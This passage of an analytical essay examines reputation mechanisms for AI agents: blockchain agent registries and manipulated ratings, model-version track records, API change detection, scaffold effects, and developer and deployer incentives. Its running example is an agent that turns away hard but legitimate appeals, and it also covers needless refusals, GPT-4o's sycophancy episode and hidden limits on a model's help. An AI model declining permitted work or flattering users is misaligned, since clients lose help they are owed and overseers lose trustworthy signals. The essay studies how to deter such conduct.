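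Starting again is easy for anyone who can register names in bulk, and Xiong and colleagues found a single transaction that registered 182 names. An owner can also leave a bad record behind by moving to another blockchain, because each blockchain has its own registries and owners themselves declare which of their registrations belong together. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a central name that the owner cannot transfer, and therefore cannot sell, with signed links to the agent's registrations elsewhere. But the name derives from the agent's account, so an owner could presumably get a new one by opening another account.

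An agent can benefit from a reputable agent's record by impersonating it. A commenter in the *ERC-8004* thread pointed out that, under an early draft, someone could register an agent under a web domain they didn't own, because the program on the blockchain could not check who owned it. This would fool only clients who didn't check the website. In the deployed version, an impostor could list a well-rated agent on another blockchain as its own second registration, and the registry would not verify the claim.

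By contrast, somebody who copied AppealDesk's model, prompts and letter templates would have an agent that wrote equally good appeals, but it would have no reviews and would have to pay a newcomer's dues. With names like these, clients can therefore come across a bad agent with a good record as well as a good agent with none.

### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. The sample has 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

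| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

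Most of the names are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of them point to no file, as do 37% on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, most have a valid file, but few of those files list a service that a client could use.

The ratings are easy to manipulate. Among ratings that appear to use a scale from 0 to 100, one extra rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90. The registry also accepts numbers far outside that scale. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would bring that average to zero. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings have no evidence of a payment or a task.

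To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged groups with a common source. This could catch some innocent people, since one business can fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. But members of the largest groups worked through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same tags, which makes coordination more likely. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

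The agents registered under these names have also earned little money. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of a rating that could change its score, but it means v is close to zero for most of these agents, so an owner loses almost nothing by abandoning the name.

These findings count strongly against ERC-8004 as it ran in its first months, but they don't show that registered names must fail. Anyone can register or post a review on these blockchains. A marketplace that checked sellers' business documents and accepted reviews only from paying customers would remove most of the opportunities for abuse that Xiong and colleagues describe.

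### Whether a declined job leaves a trace

Even a secure name with honest reviews might not discourage AppealDesk from declining the off-label appeal. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the agent can steal and vary its effort, but it cannot turn down a job, and F changes with the quality of the service it delivers. If AppealDesk declines a file and nobody rates the refusal, it loses the fee and gains slightly less maturity, but its average rating stays the same. Taking the file and losing the appeal could lower that average.

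Deposits can give agents more reason to avoid hard cases. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the agent forfeits its deposit only for misconduct, but Chishti and colleagues would also take it for poor performance. Suppose AppealDesk charges $50 for an appeal and forfeits $100 if the appeal fails. If a case has a one-in-five chance of success, the expected forfeit is $80, so AppealDesk would lose an average of $30 on each such case, even if it did excellent work and always kept the fee.

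ERC-8004 has no entry for an offer of work or a refusal. AppealDesk's client can still post a score of zero tagged "declined", because the deployed version accepts reviews from people the agent never worked for. But a rival could post the same review, and readers could not tell the two apart. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. This would remove many fake reviews, but unless the system also recorded offers, it would shut out clients whom an agent had turned away, because they have no payment or task to refer to.

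A companion draft standard, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), does record jobs. A client creates a job, chooses a provider to do it and an evaluator to judge it, and pays the price into escrow held by the program. The provider submits the work. The evaluator then either marks the job completed, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the deadline passes first, anyone can trigger the refund, and the job counts as expired.

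The provider can propose a price and submit work, but the standard gives it no function for accepting or declining a job. The record of a refusal depends on when it happens. When agents compete for a job, they can send their bids to the client outside the blockchain, and the client enters only the winner, so there is no record of an agent avoiding hard jobs by never bidding for them.

If the client names AppealDesk and AppealDesk doesn't respond, the ledger shows an open job with AppealDesk as its provider. The job can stay open indefinitely, because only jobs with money in escrow can expire. The client can cancel it, but the entry then looks the same as if the client had changed their mind.

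The ledger does show when an agent abandons a job after the client has paid, because it records a funded job, no submission and a refund. Crapis and colleagues recommend turning such outcomes into reputation signals. A completed job would count in the provider's favour, a rejected one as negative or neutral, and an expired one as neutral or mildly negative. They also suggest that clients could block providers whose reputation is below a threshold, which would make each bad mark more damaging. An agent that has taken a job it will probably fail would then risk a worse mark by submitting its best attempt than by letting the deadline pass.

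## Model versions and the resetting of track records

A review posted under the name AppealDesk stays there when the company rents a different model. A record kept for the model version would instead cover every product that runs on the same weights. A version is also still in use when most complaints arrive. AppealDesk's Monday copy ran for minutes, but the same weights were probably still running in thousands of other copies when the client left the review three weeks later.

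### Pooling the outcomes of many copies

All copies of a model version share the same weights, so clients can pool their results. Suppose AppealDesk handles 20 files a week, of which 2% are hard, and its model turns away 30% of the hard ones. Estimating that 30% rate to within nine percentage points takes about 100 hard files, which is nearly five years of AppealDesk's work. Five hundred companies of that size renting the same version would together see 100 hard files in half a week.

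Ruling out a rare failure takes much more evidence. If a version fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, that works out as

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Bounding it at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. If the bound has to hold for hard cases, and these are 2% of the work, that means about 150,000 tasks. AppealDesk would need 144 years to get through them, and the five hundred companies would need 15 weeks.

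Public records are much smaller. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, published an Alignment Index in October 2026 that covers 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models, or about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model never deleted a file without permission in 3,300 sessions, the rule puts its rate of unauthorized deletion below about 1 in 1,100. But if only 2% of the sessions were hard, each model would have about 67 hard sessions, and having no unauthorized deletions in those would only put its rate in hard sessions below about 4.5%.

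The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Three thousand appeals against one exclusion in one insurer's policy are closer to a single case, because copies with the same weights will tend to make the same mistake each time. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, including choosing a restaurant for a dinner party. The agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer left out files it should have cited. Another 500 attempts at the same task would add little evidence about how these models handle other tasks.

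Pooling also cannot speed up slow outcomes. If an appeal takes a year to resolve, running ten thousand copies will not make the insurer answer sooner. Refusals to take a case are visible at once, so a pooled record could show within days that a new version turns away more cases than the old one did, but it would still take a year to learn whether those cases would have won. The five hundred companies would also have to share their results, and some of them compete with each other.

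### How long versions last

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI give the dates when the two companies retire their models. In the table, each version's life starts on the date in its name, which is usually on or shortly before its release date.

| Model version | Date in its name | Retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
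| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | due 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | due 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | due 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-image-2 | 21 April 2026 | due 10 February 2027 | under 10 months |

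Anthropic's versions used to last longer. Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 3, both released in early 2024, stayed in service for 22 and 25 months.

When outcomes take a year to appear, these lifetimes leave almost no usable record. Opus 4 retired after 13 months, when a client could have known the results of only its first month of work.

A newer version can also draw customers away long before the old one retires. According to endoflife.date, a community-maintained list of software releases, GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Those seven weeks are less than half the time the five hundred companies would need for their 150,000 tasks.

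Anthropic says it retires model versions because it needs capacity to run new ones. That reason applies as much to a version with an excellent record as to one with a poor record, so retirement is also not a judgment on the version.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A client sees only a version's name, and has to trust that whoever runs the model has left everything behind the name alone.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheap way to detect changes to an LLM API. The test sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over 24 hourly requests with their averages over the next 24. A difference far outside the usual range means something has changed. At OpenAI's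 GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year.

Chauvin and his co-authors watched 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which other companies can download and host. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

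Most endpoints don't return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without them by using prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

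Both new weights and new hardware can trigger these tests, and an alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the client doesn't know whether the old record still applies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an endpoint with an authentic copy that the tester runs, which can show whether the endpoint behaves like the genuine model. But the tester needs the weights, and for most of the leading commercial models only the developer has them.

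A developer can change a model's results without changing its weights. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But a faulty update to the software that serves the model made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours.

The OpenAI result suggests that a version name can be dependable when the developer runs the model itself. For an open-weight model, the record should also name the host. Whoever keeps the record could also run a daily test and start a new entry whenever it flags a change, so that clients don't see one score averaged over two different systems. Registered names need a similar safeguard, since an agent keeps its score when its owner swaps the model. *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026) describes a draft rule that would hold changes to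 an agent's declared configuration in a public queue before they take effect.

### Carrying a record over to a successor

When AppealDesk moves to a new model version, its clients have a long record for the old version and almost none for the new one. A rating system can discard the old record, apply it to the new version in full, or apply it at a reduced weight.

Suppose the old version succeeded in 900 of 1,000 tasks and the new one has so far succeeded in 60 of 100. A standard way to score them starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any evidence comes in. In practice this means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If w is the weight given to the old record, then

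score = (1 + 900w + 60) / (2 + 1,000w + 100).

| Rule | Weight w | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 0 | 61 / 102 | 60% |
| Partial weight | 0.2 | 241 / 302 | 80% |
| Full inheritance | 1 | 961 / 1,102 | 87% |

If the old record is given a weight of 20%, a client sees a score of 80% for a version that succeeds about 60% of the time, because the old record still counts as 200 tasks, twice as many as the new version has done. If the new version keeps succeeding 60% of the time, the score will take about 1,000 tasks to fall to 65%, or about 5,000 under full inheritance.

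The problem also affects older scoring methods. Hu and colleagues point out that the Beta Reputation System, which uses this arithmetic, assumes that the success rate never changes. TRAVOS counts every past interaction equally, however old. Both assumptions fail when a developer replaces the model's weights. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt and model combinations lost accuracy after an update. Those models were much older, but the figure is a reason not to assume that a newer version does every job better.

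A full reset does the opposite harm. Suppose the new version succeeds 95% of the time. With no record, its score starts at 50%, while the old version's is 90%. It needs about 16 outcomes to overtake the old version. Ordinary tasks supply these quickly, but hard cases are 2% of the work, so 16 of them take 800 tasks, or 40 weeks at AppealDesk. Until then, clients who choose by the hard-case score will choose the worse model, and the developer loses business for having improved it. But a developer whose model has a bad record gains from a reset, and so has a reason to release a new version number early.

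No fixed weight avoids both harms. If the old record had 20% weight, the improved version would start at 90% and lose almost nothing, but the same 200 inherited tasks would produce the misleading 80% for the version that got worse.

Limiting the number of inherited tasks helps somewhat. If the new version inherits the equivalent of 20 tasks, 18 of them successes, the declining version scores 65% after its first 100 tasks, and the improved one still starts at 86%. A limit also keeps a very long record from outweighing the new evidence, as it could if the new version inherited 20% of a million tasks, which is still 200,000.

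Comparing the two versions directly would be better than either. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and advises customers to run representative requests through both models before switching. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. During the notice period, a record keeper could give both versions the same hard files and base the weight on how closely their results agree. A new version that declines files its predecessor accepted would then inherit little of the predecessor's reputation for taking hard cases.

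It isn't always clear which model is the successor, either. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano, and GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for both GPT-5 and o3. These recommendations do not establish that one model behaves like another. A developer free to choose which old record a new model inherits would presumably choose the best one, so the rating system has to decide in advance which record carries over.

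A model's successor may come from a different product line. According to The AI Downside's blog post *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for its V4 Pro model to the smaller V4.1 Flash. Koc and colleagues later tested models under both names, and V4 Pro passed 21% of attempts while V4.1 Flash passed 40%. If V4 Pro's track record had stayed with the name, the replacement would have looked worse than it was, at least for everyday tasks like the ones tested.

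### One version in several scaffolds

Pooling also assumes that a version behaves much the same in every product. In September 2026, Arena published a study of 21 combinations of models and the coding scaffolds Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. It found that the choice of scaffold can change the cost significantly even when success rates are similar.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked how much of the difference in success between scaffolds, also called harnesses, is due to chance. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on programming tasks, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed 13% of outcomes in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same setup. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 percentage points. The difference in cost between scaffolds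 ranged from under 10% on some models to a factor of three or four on another.

There were exceptions. The OpenCode scaffold did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two with one Qwen model, and 14 points better than one of them with a DeepSeek model. In the Qwen case, many replies hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. A client would see an agent that stopped partway, although the other scaffolds completed more work with the same model.

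Results on everyday tasks are similar. The five scaffolds Koc and colleagues tested averaged between 42.9% and 45.2% across the models that ran in all of them, while the models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. Individual models' scores varied more between scaffolds than the scaffold averages did. GPT-6 Astra passed 55% of attempts in Claude Code and 65% in Pi. On the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely because it left out its sources in eight of nine attempts in Codex, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw.

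Other studies find larger effects. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. *How good is your harness?* concludes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. Some large gaps may come from how testers connect a scaffold to a benchmark. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Such gaps are still relevant to a reputation, because customers can have badly connected scaffolds too.

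A model version is therefore enough like a single agent that pooling its outcomes is useful, but the record should list both the version and the scaffold for each outcome. Anyone comparing scaffolds should first check how much results vary across repeated runs with the same version and scaffold.

Cost matters for hard cases even when success rates are equal. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task, and by 0 to 8 percentage points in success rate. If AppealDesk limits what it spends on each file, a scaffold that uses more tokens will reach the limit sooner, first on the long, difficult files. Benchmarks that let every scaffold run to the end would not show this.

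The record should also include the date, because scaffolds can change while the version's name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The last change coincided with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who used the same models directly, rather than through Claude Code or the two related products affected, had none of these problems. Users reported the problems before Anthropic's own tests reproduced them.

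Pooling across deployers can also help find the source of a refusal. If the version refuses off-label appeals at all five hundred companies, the cause is probably in the weights. If it does so only at AppealDesk, the company's prompt or software is more likely responsible. A single pooled average would hide the second case, because one company in five hundred barely changes it.

### Sanctions after retirement

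While a version is in service, a bad record can drive clients to other models. The version has no income, so the developer loses the revenue, or the host does if another company runs the model.

Once a model version is retired, it can no longer lose customers. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4 in June 2026, so a complaint that July about a file it had declined could not have driven customers away from it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes preserving the weights of retired models and interviewing the models about their retirement, partly out of concern for their welfare. Even if retirement did harm a model, it would not work as a penalty for avoiding hard cases, because versions that took hard cases are retired too.

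A penalty for a version's conduct therefore has to fall on someone who is still there when the evidence arrives and can change the next version. Customers who want compensation already pursue the developer. Panin reports a class action against Anthropic in California over the quality of paid Claude subscriptions between March and May 2026, which included the period of the Claude Code changes.

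## Developers as holders of reputation

AppealDesk's model may no longer be on sale by the time anyone learns that the declined appeal could have succeeded, but the company that trained it will probably still be selling models. A developer can therefore lose income over something an old version did, and can use the complaint to train the next version.

Developers also meet most of the conditions that Hu and colleagues set for a working reputation. A developer can last for years, keeps records and deals with the same customers repeatedly. It can't easily escape a bad name by starting over, because a new company would need new contracts, computing capacity and customers. Its owners and employees lose money when business falls. Developers are weakest on observability, because people outside AppealDesk seldom hear about a file it turned away, and those who do may not know whose model it uses.

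### Why firms protect a good name

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), asked why a firm would keep up a quality that buyers cannot check in advance and courts will not enforce. The firm could cut corners, charge its usual price and keep the savings until buyers found out. Klein and Leffler's answer is that buyers have to pay the firm more than its costs, so that it has something to lose. If this premium brings in π a month and the monthly interest rate is r, the firm does better by keeping up quality when

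π/r > G,

where π/r is the value today of earning the premium forever and G is the one-time gain from cutting corners. At 1% a month, a premium of $200,000 a month is worth $20 million, so the firm would not cheat for less than that. A firm that sells at cost has no premium and nothing to lose.

This theory fits open-weight models badly. Several hosts can sell access to the same weights and compete on price, so each earns only a small premium, and the developer may earn nothing from the sales.

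Most large developers sell many models under one name, a practice economists call umbrella branding. Birger Wernerfelt argued in 1988 that a firm using an established name for a new product is in effect posting a bond, since buyers who dislike the new product may stop buying the old ones too. Mary Sullivan (1990) found that reports of the Audi 5000 accelerating by itself also reduced demand for other Audi models. A developer that calls its next model Claude or GPT gives up some of the fresh start that a new version would otherwise get.

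Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) covers groups whose members act separately. Outsiders see only part of each member's past, so they judge members partly by the group. A period of bad behaviour can damage a group long after the culprits have left, because newcomers whom nobody trusts gain little by behaving well. A developer's model versions form such a group, and the developer has reason to protect the group's reputation because it earns the income from every version. AI developers as a whole form another group, but each has less incentive to protect that group's reputation because the damage is shared. If people conclude that AI services turn away hard cases, every developer loses business, including those whose models took the cases.

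### How large the loss has to be

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers find out quickly and all leave. With hard-case avoidance, most buyers never find out. Suppose a developer saves $1 million a month by training its model to turn away long, difficult tasks, and each month there is a 5% chance that customers notice. If they do, the developer loses future profits worth L. Avoidance stops paying when

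0.05 × L > $1 million,

so L has to exceed $20 million. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to continue until customers notice. That takes 20 months on average, by which time it has saved an average of $20 million.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. The loss would have to exceed $100 million if the monthly chance of detection were 1%, but only $5 million if it were 20%.

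Umbrella branding can make a developer's potential loss large enough to deter avoidance. Suppose the customers with difficult tasks are worth $8 million in future profits, which is too little to deter avoidance at 5%. If the developer's other customers are worth $1.5 billion and buy 1% less after the news, the developer loses another $15 million, and the total of $23 million is enough.

But attempting hard tasks can also damage a developer's reputation. If there is a 10% chance each month that an attempt goes wrong publicly and costs the developer $5 million, avoiding hard tasks saves another $500,000 a month on average. The loss needed to deter avoidance then rises from $20 million to $30 million.

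Errors are also easier to notice than refusals. A patient whose appeal letter cites the wrong policy can show it to a reporter, but one whom the agent turned away has no way of knowing what a good letter would have achieved. AppealDesk's client found out only because a friend worked in hospital billing. Even then, a single refusal can look like caution, and only a count of many refusals shows a pattern.

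A developer can also limit a model's help without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5, a document describing the model and its tests, on a safeguard that made Fable less effective at requests to help build frontier language models. According to a changelog in a later copy of the card, Anthropic replaced this description with one of a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model. The restriction was a policy against helping competitors, so it isn't hard-case avoidance as such, but a developer could hide avoidance in the same way. The public learned of this limit because Anthropic had disclosed it.

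### From complaints to a changed model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

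OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behavioural problems, even when user tests looked good.

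So feedback reached a company that could act on it, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions, then the model, then its rules for future models. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of public criticism and its own monitoring, and it mentions no lost customers or revenue. But in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI thanked the people who spoke up.

Avoidance would be much harder to correct this way. Anyone who received absurd praise could recognise it and show it to others, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. AppealDesk sees fewer than two hard files a month, and its clients have no thumbs-down button that reaches the developer. The ratings also contributed to the problem, because users had rewarded individual answers that looked bad once people compared them. OpenAI's examples of behaviour that can now block a launch are hallucination, deception,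 reliability and personality. The list doesn't include needless refusal, although reliability might cover it.

### Needless refusals in system cards

Developers do measure some refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, reports how often several models wrongly declined requests on sensitive subjects. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models twice, once without added instructions through the API that deployers use, and once with the instructions they receive on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai.

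| Model | Needless refusals, model alone | Needless refusals on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

These rates are very low, and Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 in both settings. OpenAI also presents fewer needless refusals as a selling point. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones, but it gives no figures.

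Publishing a rate of needless refusals also exposes a developer to criticism, and developers evidently expect people to care about these numbers. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.23%, against 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and a LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, called this "importantly worse", though still acceptable.

However, the tests leave out a large source of refusals, because Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards it applies in production. These include classifiers, separate programs that block requests about subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that when the outside firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index in Fable's place. These were mostly science questions. Some of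 those diversions may have been warranted, and the customer still got an answer. Even so, 8% is far above the 0.01% or 0.59% in the table, and a customer choosing a model for scientific work would want to know that.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block less harmless work than Fable 5's did at launch, but that they will still block some because it wants a wide safety margin for such a capable model. The deterrence calculation would predict this choice from a company that expects to lose far more from one serious attack than from annoying many programmers. It may also be the right decision for the public.

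A developer with a reason to reduce needless refusals has ways to do so, though they take work. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, explain that training a model to be safe often makes it refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. In the open models they studied, the reasoning before an answer often only confirmed a decision to refuse. They trained a small model to explore the dangerous reading of a request in its reasoning, with a separate reward for a safe final answer. It balanced safety and helpfulness better than the other open models of its class and size that they compared.

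None of these figures measures the kind of refusal in the AppealDesk case. An off-label appeal is difficult but not dangerous, and a model could score 0% on Anthropic's test and still refuse every long insurance file. The figures suggest that developers will work to reduce refusals that somebody counts and publishes, but they are weak evidence about other refusals.

### Divided blame and shared models

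Even a client who notices a refusal may blame the wrong company. The developer can blame AppealDesk's instructions, AppealDesk can blame the model, and both can blame the client for uploading an unclear file. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) raises the related legal question of whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by saying that the machine acted on its own.

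Divided blame weakens deterrence. Using the earlier figures, if customers notice avoidance with 5% probability but blame the developer only half the time, the chance that the developer is blamed is 2.5%. The loss needed to deter the developer therefore doubles to $40 million.

Many competing products also run on the same few models. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it listed relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If the angry client leaves AppealDesk for a rival that rents the same model, the model's developer loses nothing. If three model families were equally popular and customers chose among products at random, a third of departures would have no effect on the developer, so customers would have to move $30 million of business to cost it $20 million.

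The reply to both objections is that the developer's direct customers are mostly companies like AppealDesk, which know whose model they rent. A deployer that loses clients over refusals can compare models on its own files and switch, which passes the penalty on to the developer. Many deployers are watching the same model, so a developer that ignores them risks losing them together. But this depends on the deployer wanting to take hard cases, and if AppealDesk is happy to see them go, it has no complaint to pass on to the developer.

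### Agents without an owner

Hu and colleagues expect some future agents to have no operator to sanction, and describe three stages that could lead to this. In the first, an identifiable company runs the agent and bears the consequences. In the second, agents delegate to other agents, and the person nominally in charge takes the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. In the third, nobody is in charge of the agent, because another agent started it or its owner abandoned it and it kept running. They point to blockchain agents that already control their own wallets and can pay for their own operation.

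Someone still trained the model that such an agent uses. If the agent rents the model from its developer, the developer can close the agent's account and has some revenue to lose. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, neither applies. An agent that needs no customers also has little reason to care about ratings.

To keep a responsible owner in place, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. The owners' names would be public. Each A-corp would have a digital key, and the law would recognise its contracts and payments only if they were signed with that key or with a permission derived from it. The managing agent could give its subordinates narrow permissions, such as spending up to $100. Investigators could then trace any signed act back to the A-corp and its owners, even after the subordinate had shut down. The A-corp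 could not disown the act by saying that the subordinate had exceeded its authority.

Arbel and colleagues think holding only human owners responsible would not be enough. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violent crime but not the employee. The employer often cannot foresee the crime, but the employee can choose not to commit it. An A-corp's property is meant to give its agents a similar reason for restraint, since they need money and computing power whatever their goals.

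This argument is weaker for avoiding hard cases than for crime. A single crime may surprise the owner, but avoidance is a pattern that the owner can see by counting declined files.

An A-corp would give a reputation a lasting name to attach to, with money behind it, and making its owners public would let clients recognise people who close one A-corp and open another. It would not by itself penalise refusals, because Arbel and colleagues designed it to pay for harms and broken contracts, and turning down a new client is usually neither. They also favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than the A-corp is worth. If it is worth $50,000 and avoidance has a 5% chance of being detected each month, the threat of losing it all deters only avoidance that saves less than $2,500 a month.

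Critics also doubt that the A-corp would work as intended. *THE STATIC AGENT ASSUMPTION* argues that the design assumes agents are lasting entities with stable intentions, which may not be true. That objection matters less for a rating, since clients can judge the company's results without knowing what its agents intend. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), raises a more practical difficulty. Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners but no human managers, so if an owner paid no attention, there could be nobody to answer a complaint.

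In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies of this kind, called "Automated Companies" and run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm that its agents caused. But as the A-corp's designers point out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. A victim, or a client who wanted to leave a review, might never learn which company's agent was involved.

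### The deployer as the other candidate

AppealDesk is better placed than the developer to know about the declined appeal and to do something about it soon.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What it can lose | Future sales of all its models | The value of one product or small company |
| What it can see | Use of the model across many products, but seldom how a case turned out | The files clients submit, and which ones the agent declined |
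| What it can change | The training of the next version | The instructions, intake form, spending limit and choice of model, often the same day |
| How easily it can start again | With great difficulty | Easily, if it is small |

A much smaller penalty is also enough to deter a small company. AppealDesk handles about 87 files a month and turns away roughly one hard file every two months. If each hard file would have cost $200 more in staff time and computing than the client paid, the company saves about $100 a month by avoiding them. With a 5% chance of detection, a loss of $2,000 is enough to deter it. At $50 an appeal, that is about half a month's revenue, and one angry review could plausibly cost that much.

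A deployer's instructions can affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. In Anthropic's own figures, all four models refused more of these requests with the claude.ai instructions than without them. The instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%. Anthropic is both developer and deployer on claude.ai, so both unnecessary refusals and unsafe responses hurt it. When the developer and deployer are different companies, customers can blame the model for refusals caused by the deployer's instructions.

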